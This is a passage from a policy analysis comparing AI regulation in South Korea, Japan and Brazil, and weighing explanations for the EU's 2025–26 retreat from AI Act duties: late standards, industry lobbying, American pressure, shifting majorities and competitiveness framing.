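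Toby Young, another Conservative peer, argued that companies building the most capable models already have a commercial incentive to be safe, citing Anthropic's decision to submit Mythos to the British institute. He feared that regulation would put Britain at a disadvantage and favour large companies that can afford compliance departments. Anthropic had also held Mythos back from the public, but Mike Watson, a Labour peer, had warned earlier in the debate that a more profit-driven company might not do the same with a dangerous model. Young's point about small companies is a good argument against broad rules like the AI Act's high-risk duties, but a weak one against Labour's original promise, which concerned only a handful of the richest AI companies.

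Guy Black, a Conservative peer and newspaper executive, gave a different reply to the fear that companies would leave, citing Google. The day before the debate, Google had said it would give publishers more control over their work worldwide, after Britain's competition authority imposed conditions on its search business. The company changed its product and stayed, although this is only one case and Google earns a lot from search in Britain.

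Byrne's committee argued that better safeguards would also help the economy, because people and businesses will not use AI widely unless they trust it. The European Commission had made the same argument for regulation in 2020. Neither measured how much distrust was costing the economy. The committee's claim that voluntary cooperation is unreliable is easier to support, because it follows from the institute's legal powers.

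Tarassenko warned that a future British government could repurpose or close the AI Security Institute overnight because it has no independent legal status. He proposed a bill to make it a statutory body, but the bill was not drawn in the ballot that gives members' own bills time for debate.

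## South Korea, Japan and Brazil: AI laws that combine promotion with safety duties

Politicians in South Korea, Japan and Brazil also talked about catching up, but their countries kept working on general AI laws while Britain, Canada and Australia shelved theirs. South Korea's government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and Japan's government wants Japan to be the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. In Brazil, the deputy in charge of the AI bill said the country must not miss its opportunity in the new digital economy, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

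As of early December 2026, South Korea has a law with binding duties but has suspended the fines for breaking them. Japan has a law without penalties, and Brazil has a much stricter bill that only one house of its Congress has passed.

### What South Korea's AI Basic Act requires

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, with 260 of the 264 members present voting in favour. The act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its first article gives it the aims of protecting human rights and "strengthening national competitiveness", as translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

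Much of the Act is industrial policy. The official contents list, published in English by KLRI (2025), a government-funded legal institute, includes articles on training data, small firms, start-ups, skilled workers, regional clusters and data centres. Most duties for companies are in Articles 31 to 36. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (IAPP) divides the duties into disclosure rules for generative and high-impact AI, safety rules for the most capable models, and wider duties for high-impact systems.

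AI is high-impact if it could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and a company offers it for one of ten listed uses. These include energy supply, medical devices, school assessment, hiring and lending, and the government can add more by decree. A company that sells a CV-screening tool in Seoul may therefore have to:

- plan how it will manage the tool's risks
- explain the tool's results and main criteria as far as is technically possible
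- protect users and have people supervise the tool
- keep records of these measures

The vendor only has to "make efforts" to assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights. However, public bodies must give preference to high-impact products that have had such an assessment. This form of promotion gives vendors that want government contracts a commercial reason to do the assessment.

The protection is narrower than the list of uses suggests. The duties apply to companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. An employer that only uses the CV tool counts as a user and has no comparable duties. When the law took effect, officials at the science ministry, which enforces it, said that a system would generally not be high-impact if a person made the final decision. Their clearest existing example of a high-impact system was a self-driving vehicle that needs no human driver.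 The CV tool's vendor may therefore have no high-impact duties if recruiters make the final choice. The EU treats the same tool as high-risk even if the recruiter can overrule it.

A company that is unsure whether its AI is high-impact can ask the ministry to decide. Six months after the Act took effect, companies still found the criteria unclear, according to the business newspaper Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026).

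### The Korean threshold for safety duties

The Act's safety duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold set by presidential decree that is ten times the EU's. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text is well above the EU threshold but would need almost three times as much computation to reach South Korea's.

The duties apply only to a model that meets all of the decree's criteria, according to Digital Today, a Korean technology news site. Besides meeting the computation criterion, the model must use the most advanced techniques and pose a risk of broad, serious effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. When the Act took effect, the ministry said that no model, Korean or foreign, met every condition. Epoch AI had estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, so it probably met the computation criterion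 but not one of the others.

A reasonable argument for the extra criteria is that a threshold alone could catch harmless models. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, an American think tank that usually favours light regulation, criticised the Act for "blunt regulatory triggers". But the Korean criteria can only take models out, so they cannot bring in dangerous models that the threshold misses. The European Commission can add such models individually.

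The developer of a model that meets the criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, have a system for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. The law firm Baker Botts' summary of the draft rules, *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, also mentions deadlines for reporting incidents.

Large foreign providers without a Korean office must appoint a local representative. The draft decree applied this rule to companies with total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly US$700 million), AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of a million Korean users a day, according to Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*. The most obvious candidates are the two companies named in the Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. The rule gives the ministry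 a contact in Korea even when a company's models are below the threshold for safety duties.

### Small fines, suspended for at least a year

South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, about US$20,000. For a large company, the EU's maximum fine for breaching duties on high-risk AI systems is at least several hundred times as much.

The Korean fine also covers few breaches. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists failing to appoint a representative, disobeying a corrective order and refusing an inspection as grounds for a fine. Failing to tell users about generative or high-impact AI can also lead to one. But if a vendor never writes a risk plan, the ministry must first investigate and order it to write one, and can fine it only if it ignores the order. An order to suspend a product would probably worry most companies more than the fine.

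Even these fines are on hold. The ministry announced a grace period of at least one year when it published its draft decree in November 2025 (MSIT, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*). It is also holding back on investigations. According to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency that advises exporters, exceptions are possible for serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations. A hiring tool that rejected thousands of women might qualify, but the ministry would first have to learn of the case.

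According to ministry documents quoted in IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, the grace period should have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". That is true of penalties, but the duties already apply. A hospital buying high-impact software can ask to see the vendor's risk plan now, and the vendor cannot reply that the law is not yet in force.

### Attempts to delay the Korean law, and amendments since

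In April 2025 Hwang Jung-a, a member of the Democratic Party, proposed delaying the duties for three years, but South Korea's National Assembly did not adopt the proposal. Late that year the Startup Alliance, an industry group, surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups and found that only 2% had a system for complying.

South Korea's government decided in December to keep the start date. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised flexible enforcement. This gave companies much of the practical relief they wanted, and unlike the EU, the ministry could provide it without a new law.

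In October 2026, Amazon's cloud business praised South Korea's emphasis on guidance in the first year of its AI law as a model for other countries, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. Amazon sells AI services, so its praise suggests that companies find the law easy to comply with, but is weaker evidence that the law improves safety.

The first amendment, in force since 21 July 2026, expanded the promotional part of the law. Public bodies must now consider AI products first when they buy, and people who have trouble using AI get support. Legislators filed nine further bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Two would ease or redistribute labelling duties, for example by exempting pictures in which AI only corrected the colours. Others would add duties, for example by making companies limit in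 advance what their AI agents may do, or by treating systems that assign work to employees as high-impact.

One bill, from the conservative opposition, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety, including those below the computation threshold. In early August, all nine bills were still at an early stage.

### Japan's law without penalties

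Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and the law took full effect that September. It has no high-risk class, no computation threshold and no fines. Its principles include raising Japan's international competitiveness. The government had reason to think the country was behind, since a communications ministry survey found that 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 69% in the United States and 81% in China.

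The Act deals with harm through three articles. Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms. Article 16 requires it to analyse cases in which AI has violated people's rights and use the findings to give companies guidance, advice and information or take other necessary measures. Article 7 requires companies that develop, supply or use AI in business to cooperate with government measures.

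If a hiring tool turned out to reject women unfairly, officials would ask the vendor for an explanation and then advise it to fix the tool. If the vendor refused, they could warn the public. The Act does not expressly mention naming companies, but the government told legislators it could name them in serious cases. The vendor could then lose customers, which may matter a great deal in a market where large buyers avoid scandal, though the maker of a little-known foreign app has less to lose. Officials can also use privacy, copyright or criminal law, which, unlike the Act, carry penalties.

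Unlike the EU's high-risk rules, this process generally starts only after someone has noticed a problem. The guidelines, which the government adopted in December 2025, encourage companies to assess risks earlier but do not require them to.

Two early cases show how Japan's government uses its influence. In October 2025 it asked OpenAI to stop its video generator Sora 2 from infringing copyright, after users made clips of well-known anime characters. The digital minister said the government could use the AI Promotion Act if OpenAI did not solve the problem voluntarily. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office asked X to stop Grok from producing sexualised images of real people, and AI minister Kimi Onoda said legal measures were possible if nothing improved.

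OpenAI and X both tightened their rules, but pressure from Japan was only part of the reason. OpenAI had already promised rights holders more control, and X was under pressure from several governments at once, some of which had blocked Grok or opened formal investigations. These cases also involved famous products and visible harm, which made it much easier to shame the companies than it would be over a test they had not run.

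In December 2025 the cabinet also adopted the first AI Basic Plan under the Act. The plan mainly promotes investment and wider use of AI, but it includes a large expansion of Japan's AI Safety Institute, which had only about 30 staff. The institute cannot force a developer to provide a model.

### Brazil: what the Senate took out of Bill 2338

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 looks more like the EU's AI Act than South Korea's or Japan's law does. A commission of jurists wrote the original, and the president of the Senate introduced it in May 2023. The Senate approved a revised version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies the following March, according to official Senate records.

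The rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, rewrote the bill several times in between. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), a committee record, shows 149 amendments by late November. The approved text is weaker than earlier versions in several ways.

| Provision | Earlier version | Senate text, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before sale | Compulsory for every AI system (2023) | Compulsory for general-purpose and generative AI, otherwise voluntary |
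| Credit scoring | High-risk (2023) | Not on the high-risk list |
| Algorithms that recommend content on large platforms | High-risk (2024 drafts) | Not on the high-risk list |
| Harm to the integrity of information | A reason to classify a system as high-risk (2024 drafts) | No longer a reason |
| Compensation for harm from high-risk AI | Liability without proof of fault (2023) | Depends on existing civil and consumer law |

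The changes came at different times. In May 2024 the consumer group Idec (2024) was already complaining that credit scoring was missing, and the Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024), a network of digital rights groups, wanted part of the original high-risk list restored. The rules on platforms and information were removed in the last days before the vote. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news site, blamed an earlier failed committee vote on lobbying by technology companies and the national industry confederation, and on resistance from the right. It also reported that the government and the opposition made a deal on 5 December, and that Gomes removed some of the disputed passages so that the committee could approve the bill.

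Opposition senators mainly objected to the platform rules as a threat to free speech. Economic arguments mattered more for other provisions. According to the rapporteur's report published by the Senado Federal, one amendment would have deleted the guidelines on protecting workers on the grounds that they were excessive bureaucracy and could limit the use of AI. The Senate kept general guidelines on protecting workers, as well as rules on copyright. Gomes also preferred to divide supervision among existing regulators to "debureaucratise" it, Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado adia mais uma vez votação de regulação* reported.

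The remaining bill is still demanding. It classes hiring tools as high-risk, and companies must assess their impact, test them and take steps against discriminatory bias. People affected by such a system can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have extra duties before release. Fines can reach 50 million reais (about US$9 million) per breach or 2% of the company's revenue in Brazil, and authorities can suspend a system.

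### The Chamber has yet to agree on a text

The Chamber's special committee held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025. The research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025) concluded from them that Brazil was looking for a path between American self-regulation and a more centralised European model. Business groups were less comfortable with the Senate's version. An opinion article in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) argued that a law meant to provide predictability might reduce it.

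The Senate bill also had a constitutional weakness, because only the president may propose laws that create or reorganise federal agencies. In December 2025 the government therefore sent Congress a separate bill to set up the supervisory system. Brazil's data protection authority would lead that system, according to *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2026) from the national lawyers' institute (IAB).

Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the Chamber's rapporteur, had not finished his report by June 2026. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote and wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The Senate would have to consider any changes. In July the leadership put off the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026).

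The Senate's text therefore remains the last version that either house has passed. The Chamber has not settled which duties it would remove, but it is fairly clearly moving towards lighter ones. In a critical article from late November, *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*, Prado (2026) describes Ribeiro as favouring more flexible duties for the industry.

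Ribeiro was also rapporteur for a bill giving tax breaks to data centres, with an estimated cost of 7.2 billion reais from 2026 to 2028. Sobreira (2026) reports in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* that he wanted Congress to give this bill priority but refused to put the incentives in the AI bill. Separating them makes each bill simpler, but the industry can then get its incentives without accepting the duties, whereas the Korean Act put both to a single vote.

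Even if Congress passes the Senate's text early in 2027, most of it will not apply until 2029, because it allows two years for preparation.

### The three compared

| | South Korea | Japan | Brazil (Senate text, not in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it | Companies that develop, supply or use AI, but only to cooperate with the government | Developers, distributors and organisations that use AI |
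| Before release | Risk plan, explanations, human supervision and records for high-impact AI | Nothing compulsory | Impact assessment and testing for high-risk AI |
| After a breach | Corrective order, then a fine of up to 30 million won; fines suspended until at least January 2027 | Guidance, advice and possibly publicity | Fines of up to 50 million reais or 2% of Brazilian revenue; suspension |
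| The most capable foreign models | Covered above 10²⁶ operations if they meet the other criteria | Covered by voluntary guidelines and requests | Covered if they pose systemic risk |

### Does putting promotion first protect safety duties?

For now, the vendor of a CV tool may have more duties in South Korea than in the EU, where the high-risk rules do not start until December 2027. Suspending fines also does less lasting damage than suspending duties, because suspending fines does not by itself exempt any product, while the EU's delay can permanently exempt systems sold before the new date.

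But the comparison will probably reverse when the EU rules start, because the European vendor will then have to meet the full set of high-risk duties. The Korean vendor may escape the high-impact duties because a recruiter makes the final decision. Even if those duties apply, it would risk only a small fine for breaking them. The stricter EU law could therefore still protect more people than the Korean one despite starting 16 months late, provided that legislators do not postpone it again.

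Promotion probably helped the Korean duties survive. Legislators who cared mainly about industry had reasons to vote for the Act, and the ministry that promotes AI had an interest in defending it. But the duties also demanded little of companies, which gave opponents less reason to fight them. Japan is the extreme case, since its law has hardly any duties for companies to try to postpone. In Brazil, the Senate and the industry have fought over substantial obligations, and so far no law has resulted.

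The EU's strict law has clearly done better than Japan's or South Korea's for the most capable models. The EU kept its duties for these models on schedule and has used them to demand information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Japan can only request information, and South Korea's duties apply only under conditions that no model met when its law took effect. If Korean legislators want to change that, the threshold is easy to lower because it is set in a decree, not in the Act. That also means a future minister could raise the threshold or extend the grace period without a vote.

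## What drove the shift

There are five common explanations for the retreat from AI rules: technical standards and national authorities were not ready, European industry wanted relief, American companies and the US government pressed for it, elections changed who held power, and officials had come to see rules mainly as a burden. Several can be true at once, so evidence for one does not rule out the others. The most useful cases are those where the explanations predict different outcomes.

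| Suggested main cause | What one would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late standards and authorities | Changes only to duties that depend on them, and no retreat elsewhere | The Commission also tried to end duties that needed no standards, and Britain, Canada and Australia retreated too |
| European industry | Most relief where European companies bear the cost | Largely true, although Mistral's request for a pause failed |
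| American companies and government | Most relief for general-purpose models and large platforms | Duties for general-purpose models kept their dates |
| Changed majorities | The right outvotes everyone else, and centre-left governments keep their plans | Many members outside the right voted for the delay, and centre-left governments in Britain and Australia dropped their plans |
| Competitiveness framing | Cuts to whatever counts as a burden, in every field | The Commission proposed about a dozen omnibus bills, but legislators rejected some of the cuts |

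### Late standards and authorities

The AI Act's timetable is the best evidence for this explanation. The duties for general-purpose models and most of the transparency duties had codes of practice and began on time, while the duties for high-risk systems lacked standards and were postponed. The companies' nationality explains this pattern less well, because the transparency duties bind European companies too.

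Slow national authorities also explain why legislators gave governments another year to set up the sandboxes. Lobbying does not explain the delay, because companies wanted to test products in the sandboxes.

Missing standards do not explain the rest of the Commission's proposal. An employer can teach recruiters about AI without a technical standard, and the AI literacy duty had already applied for nine months when the Commission proposed to end it. A vendor does not need a standard to fill in a registration form, and the lower fines for small mid-caps had nothing to do with late standards. Outside the EU, the British, Canadian and Australian governments gave up their plans even though they faced no comparable deadline for standards.

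Choices by member states and the Commission also contributed to the delays. There is no good public evidence that companies deliberately slowed work on the standards, though some critics suspect that industry wanted them to be late.

Late standards were very likely a major reason for the postponement, which would very likely have been much harder to pass if the standards had been ready on time. The late standards explain almost none of the other cuts.

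### European industry

The relief went largely to duties that European companies pay to comply with, as one would expect if those companies drove the change. The postponed high-risk duties fall mostly on European firms, and the relief for small mid-caps does not help large American developers. Machinery, the one product group that legislators moved out of the direct reach of the high-risk duties, is an industry in which Europe is strong, and American model developers had little reason to care which law governs it.

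The treatment of machinery is the best single piece of evidence for this explanation. Late standards would have justified giving every product more time, but not giving machinery a separate legal route. Manufacturers had asked for that route, citing overlapping laws.

Industry also lost several arguments. The company heads who wrote to the Commission in July 2025 did not get the longer pause they wanted, which would have included general-purpose models, and makers of medical devices stayed under the AI Act. *Deal over EU's AI omnibus package represents political victory for business* (Newman, 2026) described the May agreement as a win for companies. Two months later, many of the 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies interviewed by Politico complained that the wider simplification programme was too slow, costly and complicated (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost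 no one*). Both accounts can be right, because companies gained a lot compared with the 2024 Act but less than they had asked for. Companies also have a reason to sound dissatisfied while more omnibus bills are on the way.

European industry very likely shaped the content of the law, especially on machinery. Its role in the original decision to reopen the Act is less certain. National ministers were already discussing a delay before the July letter, and some may have independently concluded that one was needed because the deadlines were close.

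### What lobbying papers can prove

The most detailed research on corporate influence is *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate lobbying. It compares each change in the Commission's November 2025 proposals with passages from papers that technology companies and their associations had sent to the Commission or to national governments. Most of the examples concern data protection, but three concern the AI Act: the delay, the registration of exempt systems, and the use of sensitive data to find bias.

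The two groups did not systematically count the requests that failed. The table adds some of these, along with what became law. The threshold request comes from a statement Armangau quotes in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*.

| Request | Who made it | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish registration and the databases | DIGITALEUROPE | Only for exempt systems | No |
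| No registration of exempt systems | Dot Europe | Yes | No, but a shorter form |
| High-risk duties at least 12 months after the standards | DIGITALEUROPE | 6 or 12 months after the Commission declares support ready, with final dates | Fixed dates |
| Pause the implementation and enforcement of the Act | Meta | Only the high-risk duties | Only the high-risk duties |
| Sensitive data for bias checks in all systems and models | Google and the trade group ITI | Yes | Yes, under a stricter test |
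| Higher computation threshold for systemic risk | CCIA Europe | No | No |

The closest match is on sensitive data. Google asked the Commission to extend the permission to "all AI systems and general purpose AI models", and the Commission proposed almost exactly that. The similarity does not prove that the request caused the change. Officials could have had the same idea because they wanted companies to find more bias, and public authorities and small European firms can use the permission too. Internal drafts, meeting minutes, or evidence that the Commission changed its mind after a particular request would make the case for influence much stronger.

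The delay is a weaker match because SMEunited, several governments and the heads of large European companies also asked for more time. When many groups make the same request and the Commission agrees, the text alone does not show which of them influenced the decision.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also overstate some effects. They warn that the clause on sensitive data would let companies collect such data to train AI, but it allowed companies to use the data only to find and correct bias. They write that ending registration would remove any possibility of public oversight, but authorities could still have demanded a vendor's written assessment. Their findings are more mixed than the title suggests. On automated decisions under the GDPR, they conclude that the decisive influence seems to have come from insurers, not technology companies.

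The groups put the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying at €113 million in 2023 and €151 million by the time of their analysis, an increase of about a third. This covered lobbying on every kind of digital law, so it is unclear how much went to the AI Act. They also counted Meta's meetings with far-right members of the European Parliament, which rose from one in the previous term to 38 in the first year and a half of the current one. Meta's main request on the AI Act, a general pause, still failed.

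Lobbying papers are good evidence of what companies wanted and when they asked for it. They support moderate confidence that technology companies influenced particular clauses, but much less confidence that these companies caused the change of direction.

### American pressure

The Trump administration criticised European technology rules from its first weeks. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Ten days later, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and rules. In April, Bloomberg reported that the American mission to the EU had written to the Commission objecting to the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. In August, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that kept digital rules he considered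 discriminatory.

The threats continued after the Commission proposed the omnibus. On 24 November 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower steel tariffs to changes in Europe's digital rules. In December the US Trade Representative threatened European service companies with fees and restrictions, and named Mistral as a possible target. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on goods from any European country that taxes American digital services, according to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. In July members of Congress asked him to investigate two EU laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, under Section 301 of American trade law, which can lead to tariffs (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). In October the administration renewed its warning on steel and named the Digital Markets Act, according to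 a Politico report that Penfrat (2026) posted on Mastodon.

Most of these threats concerned taxes and the two platform laws. Of the American interventions listed here, only the letter of April 2025 directly targeted the AI Act, and it attacked the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission still published the Code, kept the start date and left the computation threshold alone. CCIA Europe complained that the omnibus "misses critical opportunities" to raise the threshold. If American pressure had been the main cause of the shift, the rules for general-purpose models should have been weakened first. *From a Right-Based Approach to Competitiveness?* (De Gregorio and Ruschemeier, 2026) points out that the Commission's digital omnibus bills also left the Digital Services Act untouched.

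Canada's digital services tax shows what successful pressure can look like. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and Canada dropped it within days. No comparable sequence of a specific demand, a threat and a quick concession on the same point is public for the EU's high-risk rules.

Still, American pressure may have had some effect. In November 2025 a senior EU official told the Financial Times that the Commission had been "engaging" with the Trump administration about adjustments to the AI Act. This is the most direct evidence of American involvement, but the official did not say which adjustments, and the talks do not prove that the Commission made concessions. A government can also yield without changing a law's text, for example by investigating companies more slowly. The postponed high-risk rules bind American vendors too, so the administration had reason to welcome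 the delay even if it had not separately demanded it.

Stronger claims about American influence lack sufficient evidence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl write that the Trump administration backed a year-long campaign for the delay, but their analysis documents requests from companies, not from the American government. Coletti, Ducci and Moro (2025), in *Digital Sovereignty and the EU's Identity Between Technological Innovation and European Values*, attribute the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive partly to American interests, but they do not show how those interests affected the decision, and the bill had been stuck for years.

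The Commission rejects the idea that Washington can dictate European rules. Xinhua reported that after Trump's tariff threat in June 2026, a spokesperson told reporters that the EU and its members had the right to regulate economic activity in Europe and would defend their "regulatory autonomy". The Commission declined to comment on the October report about steel. Such statements are weak evidence of whether the EU gave in to American pressure, since a government that had given in would probably say the same. The decision to keep the rules America disliked most is better evidence.

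The explanation may fit Britain better. In February 2025 The Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the AI bill partly to align with the new American administration. By late 2026 ministers were also openly worried about losing access to American models.

American pressure was probably not the main cause of the Digital Omnibus on AI. It is fairly likely to have made European leaders more anxious to appear friendly to business, but that effect is hard to separate from their other reasons for wanting to.

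### Changed majorities

The European elections of June 2024 moved Parliament to the right. According to the Jacques Delors Centre, many leaders of the European People's Party (EPP), von der Leyen's conservative group, thought the regulation of her first term had gone too far, especially on the environment. Their dissatisfaction helps explain why simplification became a priority across the Commission.

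The EPP can also now pass laws without its usual partners, the Social Democrats and liberals, by voting with the parties to its right. It did this on 13 November 2025 to weaken companies' sustainability duties, six days before the Commission proposed the AI omnibus. That gave centre-left members a reason to compromise on other bills, because the EPP could credibly threaten to do it again.

Social Democrats, Greens and liberals at first sent letters of protest about the omnibus drafts, according to CEPA, an American think tank. The liberals called some of the draft changes "extremely worrying". Yet in March 2026 Parliament adopted its position on the AI bill by 569 votes to 45. The EPP and the parties to its right hold roughly 380 of the 720 seats, so at least about 190 of the votes in favour came from other members. The previous Parliament had adopted the AI Act itself by 523 votes to 46.

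Many of the political groups that had supported the law also supported the 2026 bill, so a new majority did not simply outvote the people who had made the law. The version these groups supported restored registration and the stricter test for sensitive data, which made it milder than the Commission's. The new balance of power probably helped get the bill onto the agenda, while the centre limited what it did.

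*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) offers broader evidence that left and right disagree about AI. It uses about 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments between 2023 and 2026 to study how politicians talk about AI and work. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55.2% were to enable or invest in AI, and 21.8% were to regulate or restrict it. Parties of the mainstream and radical right favoured enabling AI without restrictions. The left was more critical but divided. Social democrats still favoured adoption, while the radical left was the clearest supporter of restrictions. A shift to the right should therefore make AI rules harder to pass. But because the study concerns work, it does not show how these parties would vote on medical software or biological weapons.

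National cases fit this explanation less well. The German government that fought binding rules for foundation models in 2023 was a coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and liberals. Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, was from the Left when the country asked for a delay in June 2025. The British and Australian governments that dropped their plans were also centre-left.

The rightward shift probably helped put the AI Act on the list of laws to simplify, but it is a poor general explanation for the retreat in other countries.

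### The framing itself

Ideas about competitiveness could also have had their own effect. If officials treat rules mainly as a burden, they will look for duties to cut in every field at once, even where nobody has trouble complying.

That is roughly what happened in the Commission. Stan reports that it has proposed around a dozen omnibus bills since February 2025, in fields including defence, energy, chemicals, agriculture and technology. De Gregorio and Ruschemeier count more than half of its 2026 proposals as omnibus acts. The Commission set its targets of 25% and 35% for cutting administrative burdens before it decided which parts of the AI Act to change. A department that has to contribute to such a target will notice a training duty with a large estimated cost, even if the duty does some good. Bruegel, a Brussels economic think tank, argues that reforms should start from an analysis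 of their effects, "without a preconceived goal" for how much burden to remove.

The literacy and registration cuts fit this explanation better than the one about standards. Industry groups supported both cuts, so they don't fully show whether framing or lobbying was responsible. But neither cut would have made much difference to a large technology company, and registration cost too little to justify a serious lobbying campaign.

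### The memoranda of 2021 and 2025

The Commission explains each bill in a memorandum, so readers can compare its wording from 2021, when it proposed the AI Act, with its wording from 2025, when it proposed amending the Act.

| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | "new risks or negative consequences for individuals or the society" | "implementation challenges" that could raise costs and slow innovation |
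| Who should benefit | People whose safety or rights AI could harm, and companies that gain from public trust | Mainly companies, above all small firms and small mid-caps, and public authorities |
| What counts as a cost | Harm to people, and the expense of compliance | "compliance costs" and "administrative burden" |

In 2021 the Commission acknowledged that companies would have to pay. It promised not to constrain technology unduly, and justified the expense partly by the "economic and reputational benefits" that companies could expect. A vendor that paid to test a CV tool could therefore expect something in return. The 2025 memorandum quantifies only the savings.

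The Commission also changed how it described the public. In 2021 it presented the public mainly as people whom AI could harm. In 2025 it listed "the public at large" beside businesses and national administrations as a group that would have less administrative burden. It repeated that the AI Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but it put the individual rights at stake, such as workers' rights and the rights of the child, in footnotes, whereas in 2021 it had discussed them in the main text.

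In 2021 the Commission presented protection as a way to gain a competitive advantage, but in 2025 it looked for that advantage in lighter duties. A simple word count could miss the main difference because some of the wording hardly changed. The Commission already expected AI to "provide key competitive advantages to companies and the European economy" in 2021, in a passage quoted by Coletti and colleagues, and it still wanted AI to be "trustworthy" in 2025.

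Some of the change in wording between the two memoranda would have happened even if the Commission's priorities had stayed the same, because a memorandum for a new law has to explain why the law is needed, while one for an amendment has to explain what is going wrong with the existing law. The missing estimate of lost protection is harder to excuse this way, because delaying a law affects the people it protects as well as those who must obey it.

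### Studies of how the EU talks about AI

Coletti and colleagues read 20 documents published since 2018 and found two main stories that the EU tells about itself, in which it defends liberal values and leads the world in AI regulation. They also found that the EU had seen itself as lagging behind the United States and China since at least 2018. The fear of falling behind was already there when the Commission proposed strict rules, so fear alone cannot explain why it later relaxed them. The Commission must also have changed its mind about whether rules help.

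*Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) compares American, Chinese and European strategy papers. It describes the EU as more of a bystander to the race between the two larger powers, trying instead to lead on international norms. Leading on norms becomes harder when the EU postpones its own flagship rules.

Two related studies combined close reading with software that groups sentences by topic. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) covers only EU documents. Before the AI Act, the main themes were ethical AI, data governance and risks to vulnerable groups. Afterwards, the main themes were legal duties and enforcement, and attention to the environment and the future of work declined. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success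 Look Like?*, extended the method to 13 documents from the EU and other international bodies, including the OECD and UNESCO. They coded six by hand and ran the software on all 13.

These two studies point to a move from ethics to law. They don't show the later shift from law to competitiveness, but they could hardly have found it. Golpayegani and colleagues included only policies, guidelines and laws explicitly about AI, up to August 2025, which excluded the Competitiveness Compass and the omnibus. A better test would apply the same method to the Commission's work programmes, speeches and legislative memoranda from 2019 to 2026.

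The strongest claim for framing rests on a close reading of a few recent texts. *European AI FOMO* (2026), by Felix Bieker and Katherine Nolan in Verfassungsblog, argues that the Commission acted out of a fear of missing out on AI. It cites von der Leyen's 2025 speeches and calls her prediction that AI would soon reason as well as humans spurious. That prediction looks much more plausible now than it did to Bieker and Nolan. But even if AI is as important as von der Leyen thinks, that alone does not justify postponing the testing of hiring software, since it could equally make the tests more important.

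The competitiveness framing probably explains why the Commission went beyond new dates. But its influence depended on support from Draghi, business groups and the EPP, and on late standards, which gave it a good practical argument. Parliament and the Council could also resist it, as they did when they kept registration.

### Simplification or deregulation?

The Commission insists that it is simplifying the rules without lowering protection. At the September 2025 conference on Draghi's report, it called the EU's digital rulebook "fit for purpose" and promised to keep "the same standards", as quoted by the law firm Slaughter and May. When Henna Virkkunen and Michael McGrath, the justice commissioner, presented the digital omnibus package that November, each stressed three times that it did not compromise fundamental rights, by Bieker and Nolan's count.

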